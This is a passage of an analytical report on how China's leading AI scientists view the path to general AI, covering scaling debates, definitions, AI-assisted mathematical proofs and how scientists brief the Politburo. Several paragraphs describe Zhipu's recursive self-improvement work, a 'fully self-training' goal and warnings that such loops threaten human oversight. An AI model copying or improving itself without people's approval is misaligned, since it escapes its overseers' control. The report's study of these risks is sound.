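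Spiking networks can also learn without backpropagation, the method engineers use to train large models. Backpropagation works backwards from the final error to find how much each connection contributed to it, which takes a lot of computation. Xu and Poo think rules closer to the brain's could improve this method or even replace it. Under one such rule, a connection gets stronger if its pulse tends to arrive just before the neuron fires and weaker if it tends to arrive just after. The rule needs no information from the rest of the network.

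The main attraction is efficiency, because a silent neuron needs almost no energy. In a 2024 collection of his views published by Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Yaqin pointed out that the brain runs 86 billion neurons on less than 20 watts, and estimated that large models were at least 1,000 times less efficient. He added that a person uses only a few neurons to answer a question, while a large model may use all its parameters. That second criticism no longer applies to many models. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token.

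Spiking networks are hard to train. A pulse is all or nothing, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, which makes it hard to work out which way to adjust the weight. They also save little energy on ordinary AI chips. No spiking network seems to have come close to the leading language models at general tasks.

Some brain scientists want to move further away from today's methods. In a July 2024 conference abstract, Guo Aike of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked whether there is a route to intelligence that doesn't depend on big data, big computing power or big models. Zhu's "small data, big task" approach has a similar aim, but Zhu wants to design the mind from principles, while Guo looks to the brain.

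### What the research papers show

Hannas and colleagues searched several research databases for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and large language models. They found 35, added 43 from a web search, and rejected 15 as off topic. An expert reviewed the remaining 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on problems that stand between large models and general AI.

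The list of 24 papers is less impressive than the totals. Going by the titles, only three are about spiking networks. Several are ordinary language-model research, such as a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt and a study of more efficient ways to fine-tune them. One is about how ChatGPT could open up new kinds of economics research. Zhu is an author of six, so a quarter of the examples come from one well-known critic and his colleagues.

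Tang Jie's paper presents a way to control what a language model writes, and Zhang Yaqin's is about personal assistants built on language models. One of Tang's co-authors, Yang Zhilin, went on to found Moonshot, one of China's leading language-model companies. The report treats Tang's and Zhang's authorship as support for their public statements, but people who believe in a technology also study its faults because they want to fix them.

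The search also had no comparison group. To show that Chinese researchers are unusually doubtful about language models, Hannas and colleagues would have needed to count the papers that take the opposite view and run the same search for American authors.

Their larger study from 2023 has a similar weakness. CSET collected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 on what the team considered forerunners of general AI, including memory, perception, robot navigation and emotion recognition. Only 61 of them, about 7%, discussed general AI as such. The team left out thousands of routine papers but kept some of the more advanced work on recognising faces, emotions and the way people walk. Researchers can develop advanced methods for identifying people by their walk without having any interest in general AI. The team said that the collection wasn't meant to represent Chinese AI research as a whole.

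The study also found that five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 of the papers, or 70%. The team seems to have reached 587 by adding up each institution's total, which counts a joint paper by Peking University and BIGAI twice. The true share is probably lower, though Beijing would still be well ahead.

A paper on brain-inspired computing is weak evidence of a bet on general AI, because the researchers may be trying to build a hearing aid with a longer battery life or a better model of the brain. The evidence is stronger if they say they are aiming for general AI and have spent years building a whole system for it, as Zeng has. Such papers do show that China has people who could pursue another route if large models stopped improving.

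Asking researchers directly would be a better way to learn what they expect. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 they contacted replied. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate for an even chance of this was 28 years, or about 2044, among researchers with first degrees from China, and 76 years, or about 2092, among those with American first degrees. However, many of the researchers educated in Asia were working elsewhere by then. The survey also predates the Transformer, and it covered timing rather than routes.

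### Zhang Yaqin's dates

Zhang Yaqin, the dean of Tsinghua AIR, has given more dates than most of his colleagues. In June 2024, in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), he predicted general AI within 15 to 20 years, or between 2039 and 2044. He divided the way there into digital, physical and biological intelligence, each of which would have to pass a "new Turing test":

| Kind of intelligence | What it covers | Forecast in 2024 | Later statements |
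|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Language, pictures, sound and video | Within 5 years (by 2029) | Already growing rapidly (2026) |
| Physical | Driverless cars, robots, power grids | Within 10 years (by 2034) | Breakthrough about five years away (2026) |
| Biological | Brain-computer interfaces, drugs, life sciences | Within 20 years (by 2044) | Will take longer than physical AI (2026) |

The later statements come from an interview reported in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (Ge, 2026). Five years from June 2026 is mid-2031, which fits the earlier forecast. But that forecast was easy to fit because each of Zhang's periods starts at zero, which sets only a latest date.

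The new Turing test is clearest for cars. Zhang said a driverless car would have to be at least ten times safer than a human driver and handle as naturally as a car with an experienced driver. The test is much harder to define for biology, because an AI could design an excellent drug without anyone mistaking it for a person. Zhang didn't give a standard for biology.

Zhang expects large models to remain the main technology until about 2034, but thinks something new may overturn the Transformer, diffusion and autoregressive methods by 2029. By "large model" he therefore means something broader than today's designs, while Huang's confidence rests on one of those designs. Work at Moonshot is a partial step in the direction Zhang describes. With an ordinary Transformer's full attention, a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons between tokens. According to ChinaTalk's *The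 All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yang Zhilin described a Moonshot design that uses linear attention, for which the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. He said it beat full attention on long tasks and ran six to ten times faster. The design changes an important part of the Transformer, but Moonshot still trains the result as a large language model.

In a 2025 journal editorial, *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), Zhang wrote that the gains from scaling up a model's initial training were flattening out. He expected further progress from models that spend longer reasoning and from agents, and he predicted that robots would approach human dexterity in about 2035. He also wrote "AGI" in brackets after 通用智能体, which means "general agents", so he doesn't always use the English abbreviation to mean human-level AI.

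His boldest forecast is that robots could outnumber people by around the same year, as the World Internet Conference (2026) reported. Factories had fewer than five million industrial robots in 2024, so nearly all the additional billions would have to work elsewhere, many of them in homes. Yet Zhang told Ge's newspaper that household robots face substantial obstacles because homes are complicated. His five-year estimate for a breakthrough is much more plausible than his forecast of billions of robots four years later.

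### Tang Jie changes his mind, partly

Tang Jie has worked on both language models and their alternatives. In *浅谈人工智能的下一个十年* ("On the next decade of artificial intelligence", January 2020), he wrote that the current wave of AI might end without producing systems that could reason or explain themselves. He wanted to combine deep learning with brain science and a common-sense knowledge base of trillions of items.

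His group had already built a small system along these lines, based on the same fast and slow thinking that Zhou later used. In an example from Tang's lecture slides, the question is who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. A language model, the fast part, reads about the cafe and finds two films, *Old School* and *Gone in 60 Seconds*. It then reads about each film to find its director. A second network, the slow part, works on a graph that links the cafe, the films and the directors. *Gone in 60 Seconds* came out in 2000, so the answer is Todd Phillips, who directed *Old School*. Tang admitted that the system was still weak at reasoning.

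At a conference in January 2026, Tang said that in 2019 his laboratory had paused its work on knowledge graphs and graph networks, although it was doing well in both, and moved everyone to large models. If so, his 2020 article recommended a combination that his laboratory had largely stopped pursuing.

The slides, which seem to date from about August 2023, set out a ten-year plan. Tang's team would match OpenAI within a year, teach AI to use tools within three and build embodied AI within five. General AI would follow within ten, or by about 2033. By then he wanted machines to discover scientific laws and have a basic form of consciousness. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, requires far less of general AI. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he said AGI is commonly defined as average human performance across a wide range of abilities.

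The plan also shows how closely Tang's roles overlap. In 2019 he founded Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, with Tsinghua's support to commercialise the university's research. He is still a professor at Tsinghua and is also Zhipu's chief scientist, and he has been a leading figure at BAAI. ChinaTalk describes Zhipu as focused on state customers, and the plan's first year included uses in national security and ideology. When Tang recommends a direction for Chinese AI, he could be speaking as a scientist, a supplier to the state or the founder of a listed company.

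In the January talk he still wanted to pursue several routes at once. He would keep scaling, but he distinguished "scaling the known", by adding data, from looking for methods nobody has found yet. He thought models needed better memory, the ability to keep learning and perhaps self-awareness. He also warned that China's gap with America might be widening, because most of the best American models are closed and so comparisons of open-source models overstate China's position.

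By the summer, his main interest was AI that improves AI. In July he told employees about a plan to put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). The plan's four priorities included "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". In September, Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan and set aside 60% of it, about 20 billion, for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next.

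Tang announced a first result that month. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts: Zhipu has achieved the smallest RSI loop") describes how Zhipu's model helped rewrite the software that runs it on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The system's output rose about threefold in two weeks. Yicai gives the figure as 3.2 times and adds that an agent using the larger GLM-5.3 model did most of the work on the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

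The method deals with the same problem that Zhou sees in scientific research. A 20% fall in output doesn't by itself show which part of the software an agent should change, and a full test takes hours. Tang's team therefore built many small, quick checks that show the agent whether a calculation is right, where time is being spent and which option is faster. In one case, the agent traced a delay to a software lock that the program never released. Fixing it cut the share of running time spent moving data from over 30% to under 1%.

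This is useful engineering, but it made the model faster without making it more intelligent. Speed helps with training, because a model that learns by trial and error can make more attempts on the same chips. However, engineers can't keep tripling the speed every two weeks, because they eventually reach the limits of the hardware. The harder parts of Zhipu's plan are getting models to produce their own training data and practice tasks. Tang said that true recursive self-improvement was still far off and that only the smallest loop existed.

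*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. His view has changed considerably since 2020, when he expected people to supply the missing parts of intelligence from brain science and stores of knowledge. He still thinks today's models lack something, but he now expects the models themselves to play a large part in finding it.

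In a 2024 essay, Zhang Yaqin proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Zhipu's September project probably complies with this rule, because engineers set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change, but a "fully self-training" model might not.

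## Whether larger models lead to general AI: definitions and evidence

China's leading AI scientists disagree about whether general AI has arrived, partly because they mean different things by it:

| Speaker | What general AI means | Route | Has it arrived? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun, BIGAI | An agent that can do unlimited tasks, finds tasks for itself and acts on its own values | A designed cognitive architecture with skills and values | Only in TongTong, at a young child's level | None |
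| Huang Tiejun, BAAI | A system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do | Next-token prediction on every kind of data | "To a certain extent" | None for general AI, but 2028–29 for robots at human level in everyday work |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | A machine that can do any intellectual task a person can | Specialised generalists that learn from scientific research | No | None |
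| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua AIR | Digital, physical and biological intelligence, each passing a "new Turing test" | Large models until about 2034, perhaps with a new design by 2029 | No | 2039–2044 |
| Tang Jie, Tsinghua and Zhipu | No exact definition, but he wanted it to include discovering scientific laws and a basic form of consciousness | Scaling, then models that improve themselves | No | About 2033 |

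The expectations probably differ less than the dates do. Zhang's date of 2044 allows time for brain-computer interfaces and drug design. He expected success by 2029 in language, pictures and sound, which is closer to what Huang means by general AI. Tang's date of 2033 comes from a plan for his own team, so it is as much a target as a forecast.

### One system, several verdicts

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is among the strongest models the public can use. It writes software, answers expert questions in many subjects and does some original science. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes two results relevant to the search for a theory of quantum gravity.

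Fable is general AI by Huang's definition, and so were much weaker earlier models. He would call the question open if general AI also required self-awareness. Fable probably also meets the standard of Zhipu's Zhang Peng, which is average human performance across a wide range of abilities, unless that range includes physical tasks such as folding laundry.

Zhou's definition is stricter. Fable fails the full definition if people can do even one intellectual task that it can't. But it can outperform most professionals at some valuable work, so it has reached at least the first stage in Zhou's 2024 paper. To place it higher, somebody would have to measure the share of tasks on which it beats 90% of skilled adults, and nobody seems to have done that.

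A large model might pass Zhang Yaqin's test for digital intelligence, but not for the other two kinds of intelligence. Tang's definition is harder to apply because there is no accepted test for consciousness.

Zhu would say that Fable is not general AI. It comes closest to meeting his first criterion, unlimited tasks, since people can ask it for almost anything they can put into words. It breaks a large job into smaller ones without help, but a person still sets the job. It also has standing preferences, which lead it to refuse some requests however the user phrases them. Those preferences came from Anthropic's training, though TongTong's values also came from its designers.

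Zhu and Huang's disagreement over whether general AI has arrived is mostly about what the term means. If they watched Fable work for a day, they would probably agree about nearly everything they saw but still disagree about whether to call it general AI.

The rest of their disagreement is factual, over whether developers can get the missing abilities by continuing with large models or will reach a limit that only a different architecture can remove. Huang is less certain about this than he sounds in his slogans. In the 2026 interview, he said that extending the method to every kind of data was "still just our belief" and needed more testing, in Geopolitechs' translation.

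### Problems without an answer key

Zhu compares scaling to a student who gets the exam papers in advance and never learns to think. Unsolved mathematics problems are a good test of this comparison, because nobody had the answers. Large models helped settle three famous problems between September and December 2026.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density they are:

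∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches long and thin.

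The energy stays finite even as the speed grows without limit. Suppose a patch of fluid shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit volume rises fourfold, so its total energy halves.

Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and use the equations to work out what force would produce it, but that force would usually blow up too, which would defeat the purpose. The difficult part was finding a flow in which the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result the most important AI proof to date by a significant margin.

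The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is ½, apart from some that are easy to locate. This would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the best-known formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

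In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But, as Anthropic reported, it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had managed to unpack that proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

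That proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. Nobody has a readable version yet. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages.

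The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every linear operator has an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this is also true in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. In December Anthropic published a counterexample, found by an internal Claude model, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it. The group also confirmed that the proof covers Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already had counterexamples in the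 looser setting of Banach spaces.

Few people expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. People who know a field well can be wrong by decades, which is a reason not to rely much on any date in the table of speakers.

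A student who had only seen old exam papers couldn't have done any of this, so Zhu's comparison now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. His point about self-set tasks still holds, because people chose all three problems and had spent decades stating them exactly. Zhou told a Shanghai forum in September that the older and more basic a problem is, the more room there is for AI, as 上观新闻's *百年难题被智能体攻破！上海AI实验室主任周伯文：问题越古老，AI空间越大* (2026) reported. One reason may be that an old problem comes with a precise question and a large literature.

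Mathematics is also a narrow field. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, is much broader, with questions by experts in many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable had tools and the early models did not, so the two figures overstate how much the models themselves improved, but the change is still huge for under two years. However, the exam tests only one kind of work, answering questions that have definite answers.

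### How much of this was scale?

Zhu's target is scale alone, so it matters what else went into these results:

| Result in 2026 | Model | Agents and tools | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros on the line (August) | Unreleased Claude | A coordinator that launched agents sixty times | Two mathematicians studied and validated the paper |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Unreleased OpenAI model, still in training | About 10,000 agents, with code and a stored copy of the web | Staff chose the problems and passed ideas between groups |
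| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude | Unclear | Alpöge guided the search |
| Invariant subspace (December) | Internal Claude | Unclear | Researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation |

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs, reports the sixty launches. MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

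OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes is the most detailed. The company had been training a new model since 28 August and set it to work on the open Millennium problems on 1 September. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, concerning the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler result and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. They occasionally used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

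The agents took about 88 hours to produce the proof. In that time they generated some 130 billion tokens on the problem, roughly as much text as a million novels. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

The agents used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this and said its agents never saw the pair's unpublished work.

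The model, the number of agents, the tools and the human guidance all played a part, but nobody can say how much each contributed. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a run in which its older model, GPT-6 Astra, had the same 10,000 agents, or one in which the new model worked alone. The company calls the new model a "step change", which suggests that training mattered a great deal. But it hasn't said how large the model is, and training now includes more than next-token prediction.

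In particular, it includes reinforcement learning. A model might write 100 attempts at a proof, of which a checker accepts three. The training program then makes the choices in those three more likely. No person needs to write the proof first, so the model isn't limited to predicting what people would write. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they used this kind of training for their 2025 result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also let the model run for hours instead of minutes, which brought surprisingly large gains.

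Large teams help for a simpler reason. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea. (The number is invented, and real agents share ideas, so they aren't independent.) The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. But the team only benefits if something can pick out the one good attempt. Lean can do that for a proof. If the only judge available were no better than a coin, 10,000 attempts would be worth no more than one.

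Zhu can fairly say that scale alone didn't produce these results, since the developers also added rewards, tools and many copies of the same model. But they didn't add what he says is missing, such as value functions or a designed model of cause and effect. Huang can claim that large models were the right foundation. His stronger claim, that next-token prediction is the only universal path, looks less convincing now that so much of the progress comes from training with rewards.

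### Work that nobody can mark automatically

The doubters' best evidence comes from tasks with no clear way to check the answers. One of the OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with AGI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

Choosing what to research is one such task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it.

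This is limited evidence, because the test is small and covers only one field. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, and the November scores don't show that models are getting worse. Luck is less likely to explain the gap between the models and people, because guessing would almost never reach 77%.

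Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe the same problem more generally in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, but they also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. The gap can grow even while AI improves at both kinds of task. If models' scores rise from 10 to 90 on proofs and from 10 to 30 on research judgement, the gap grows from nothing to 60 points while the weaker score triples.

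Zhu would expect this pattern, since he thinks good performance on set questions hides a lack of real understanding. But Zhou's explanation, that good feedback is scarce outside coding and mathematics, fits just as well. The models may be worse at open-ended work because they have had much less useful practice at it, and a new architecture wouldn't fix that.

Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding requires several abilities together, such as remembering who has quarrelled with whom, guessing what the couple want but haven't said, and noticing that the marquee won't fit in the garden.

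Household tests come closest to measuring this. Models mostly did badly in BIGAI's two trials, but those models dated from 2025 or earlier. No one seems to have published a rerun of either test with the models of late 2026. Other scores have risen quickly, so a low score from 2025 is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do on the same tests.

Progress may also be slower in the physical world. A model can attempt a proof millions of times more easily than a robot can repeat a physical task that often, and a robot's mistake may break something. Simulators help only to the extent that they resemble real homes. The doubters therefore have a reasonable case about robots, though it rests more on this argument than on recent tests.

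### Falling shares and working models

In July 2026 Zhu said that turmoil in technology shares had confirmed his earlier judgement. He could cite much more turmoil that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

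This is some evidence for what he says about a bubble. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* attributes the November fall partly to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, as one would expect if investors had paid too much too early. But the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value after the dot-com boom, so a 12% fall doesn't settle whether he is right.

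It has almost no bearing on his technical argument. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis fifteen days after the November sell-off, during the worst two months for chip shares.

If investors stopped paying for ever larger training runs, progress might slow. People might then conclude that scaling had failed, even though nobody had tested whether still larger models would lead to general AI.

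### Tests that would change minds

The most useful experiment would put TongTong and an agent built on a current large model in the same simulated homes, unfamiliar to both. BIGAI has published its simulator's code, so an outside group could build the homes. Each could contain ten things worth noticing, such as a running tap, a cup on the edge of a table or a grandmother looking for her glasses. Judges who didn't know which agent was which would count how many of these each agent dealt with. They would also deduct points for unnecessary actions, so that an agent couldn't score very well by tidying constantly.

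The large model should be tested twice, once with no instructions and once with a single standing instruction, such as "look after this household". Without instructions it would probably do nothing, as is already well known. If the single instruction were enough for it to match TongTong, a model would not need a new architecture to find its own tasks. Zhu could still say that the model's values weren't its own, but that would be an argument about words. If TongTong still won easily, Huang would have to explain why a model he considers general can't look after a household.

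The organisers would need to test whether an agent notices a problem separately from whether it can make the movements to fix it, since BIGAI's two household studies suggest that scores depend heavily on how the model connects to the simulated body. They could let every agent call for a person instead of acting, so that an agent that can't turn a tap could still show it had noticed the problem by saying "the tap is running".

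OpenAI could test how much scale contributes by giving its older and newer models the same unsolved problems, with each model working once alone and once in a team of 100. Problems about as hard as the Euler one would limit the computation needed. The Euler effort took about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents running for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000. A better test would use models of several sizes, all trained the same way. If the largest did no better than the smallest when both had tools and a team, Zhu would have been right about scale.

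Another experiment would test Williams's question of whether mathematical ability carries over to other work. Developers could measure a model's performance on research proposals, seating plans and household tasks before and after training it further on mathematics alone. A clear improvement would support the view that training on checkable tasks leads to general ability. If the model improved only at mathematics, developers would need a separate source of feedback for each kind of open-ended work, and general AI would probably take much longer.

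The *TASTE* test also needs to be bigger. It would need about 200 pairs to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from random guessing with reasonable confidence. The experts' labels are only opinions, so a funder could also pay for the research in both proposals of each pair and see which produced the better results. That would be expensive and take a year or more, which is also why models get so little training in this kind of judgement.

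## How scientists' views reach China's leaders

China's leaders have to decide what to do about AI before experiments like these can settle the matter. They hear from scientists through lectures, advisory posts, expert committees and written proposals, most of which leave a public record, such as a name, a date or a short official report. These records show who had access, but it is much harder to show that a scientist changed anyone's mind, because officials tend to invite people they already agree with, and a leader can repeat a phrase without knowing who coined it.

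### How a study session works

The Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so top leaders, has held regular study sessions since December 2002. An expert usually lectures on a subject such as employment, religion or quantum technology. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, counted 144 sessions by October 2020. The lecturer sits at one end of a large oval table, facing the general secretary at the other, and talks for about 80 minutes. Questions and discussion take half an hour, and the general secretary finishes with ten minutes of remarks.

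The lecturer doesn't choose the subject. Politburo members suggest topics from their own policy areas, and Party offices and commissions suggest others, according to Hart's *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities* (2021). Hart thinks Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, probably approves the final choice. Xi also chairs many of the commissions that make suggestions. The Party's Central Policy Research Office then looks for a lecturer with help from the relevant ministries, and Gore presumes that it vets both the lecturer and the text.

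Preparing a lecture takes months. Qin Yaqing, then at China Foreign Affairs University, said he spent four months and several mock seminars preparing a 45-minute talk in 2004. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk writes that a professor needed more than three months to prepare for a 2013 session on historical materialism, and that there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The lecturer's university may assemble a team to do extra research. The organisers also have requirements for the speaker's voice, speed and expression.

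So by the time the scholar speaks, officials have picked the subject, picked the speaker and probably heard the lecture. If the lecture and the leader's closing speech agree, that tells us very little. Suppose there is an even chance beforehand that a lecturer shaped the leader's view. If he did, the two would agree 95% of the time, say, and if he didn't, they would still agree 80% of the time because the organisers chose someone suitable. (These numbers are invented.) Agreement then raises the chance that he shaped it from 50% to

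0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

or 54%.

During the months of preparation, a lecturer could also influence the officials who read the drafts. They are the same sort of people who write policy, and lectures often end with "work recommendations". A scientist might persuade these officials in a rehearsal without having any effect on the Politburo itself, and nobody outside would know about it.

The best cases for direct influence are old. After Qin's lecture, Hu Jintao, then general secretary, asked the first question and later continued the discussion with him alone. Zhang Li, who ran a research centre at the education ministry, lectured on schools in August 2006 and believed he had affected policy. Politburo members heatedly discussed poor rural pupils and their teachers, and the government later raised subsidies for those pupils and waived tuition at some teacher-training universities. But Zhang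 was judging his own influence, and the government had begun to abolish fees at rural schools in western China before he spoke.

Gore counted 88 lecturers at the sessions in Hu's first term, all of them scholars. In his own first term, Xi invited 35 non-scholars, many of them officials. Gore concluded that the sessions were turning into policy signalling or "political charade". The Center for Strategic Translation also describes the topics as signals to officials across the country. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reported that after the 2025 session on AI, Party leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions. Hart found that blockchain guidelines issued by two government bodies in 2021 referred to a speech Xi had given at a session in 2019. In both cases the officials were responding to Xi's speech, not to the lecture before it.

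"Charade" may be too strong, because Xi could want his colleagues to learn about technology while also wanting to decide what they learn. In January 2026 he told a session on future industries that officials who don't follow changes in technology are like blind men feeling an elephant, and that they must study frontier science. The Party journal *Qiushi* later printed the speech, and Huanqiu carried it.

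People's Daily Online lists 24 study sessions of the current Politburo between October 2022 and April 2026. Twenty had an outside lecturer, and seven of those lecturers are listed with a post at a named university. Zheng Nanning, of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is the only AI scientist among them. Zhu Songchun, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen aren't on the list, and none of them gave the only earlier lecture on AI. The University of Nottingham's *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* includes an early count of 43 sessions, in which nine Beijing institutions supplied nearly 60% of the lecturers. This suggests that working in Beijing should have helped Zhu and Huang.

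### Gao Wen in 2018

Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, gave the first AI lecture on 31 October 2018. The State Council, China's cabinet, had published a national AI plan the year before, and the ChinaTalk contributor presumes the session was meant to clarify how officials should carry it out. The text of the lecture has never been made public.

Gao's published views on general AI are easier to find, but they come from later years. In 2021 he and Huang Tiejun co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence and possible technical countermeasures, so one of the three institute heads has at least worked on this subject with a man who briefed the Politburo. In it, they trace the danger to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people might not be able to control. In February 2025 Gao described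 AI as moving from weak (task-specific) to strong (general) AI. If he thinks the move has begun, he is probably closer to Huang than to Zhu in his views, as his laboratory is in practice.

Neither statement shows what he told the Politburo, because the first came almost three years after the lecture and the second more than six. OpenAI's first GPT model was only a few months old in October 2018, and a lecturer could reasonably have ignored it.

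Xi's reported remarks that day were mostly about industry and research. He wanted AI to serve practical needs, worried about China's weakness in basic research, and was confident in its data and large market. He also called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase he used again in 2025.

### Zheng Nanning in 2025

Zheng, who lectured on 25 April 2025, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. His research is in computer vision and pattern recognition, and he has also worked on robots and factory automation. He earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan in the early 1980s. He was a chief scientist in the 863 Program, a long-running state technology programme, and set up one of China's first experimental undergraduate courses in AI.

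From 2016 until at least 2021 he described AI as facing three challenges, which the ChinaTalk contributor sets out:

- Machines should learn without teachers.
- They should perceive and understand the world as people do.
- They should have self-awareness and emotions, and be able to reflect on their situation and behaviour.

Large models have arguably met the first, since next-token prediction needs no human labels. They have partly met the second, depending on how much understanding one credits to a model that can name nearly any object in a photograph. The third is the most demanding and goes further than anything Huang requires of general AI.

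Zheng's interests overlap with Zhu's. He promotes "intuitive intelligence", meaning machines that can deal with an uncertain physical world, and in 2023 he gave a talk on machine behaviour and embodied intelligence. If he told the Politburo what he had said in public, its members heard that machines still lacked important parts of human intelligence. But his last known statement of the three challenges predates ChatGPT, and he may have revised it since.

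Zheng takes a middle position on hype, asking scientists neither to make unrealistic promises nor to keep raising the standard for AI when it improves. He has also complained that pressure to publish makes researchers feel like ants on a hot wok and choose less ambitious projects. This complaint resembles Huang's argument for state-backed institutes, although Zheng works at a university.

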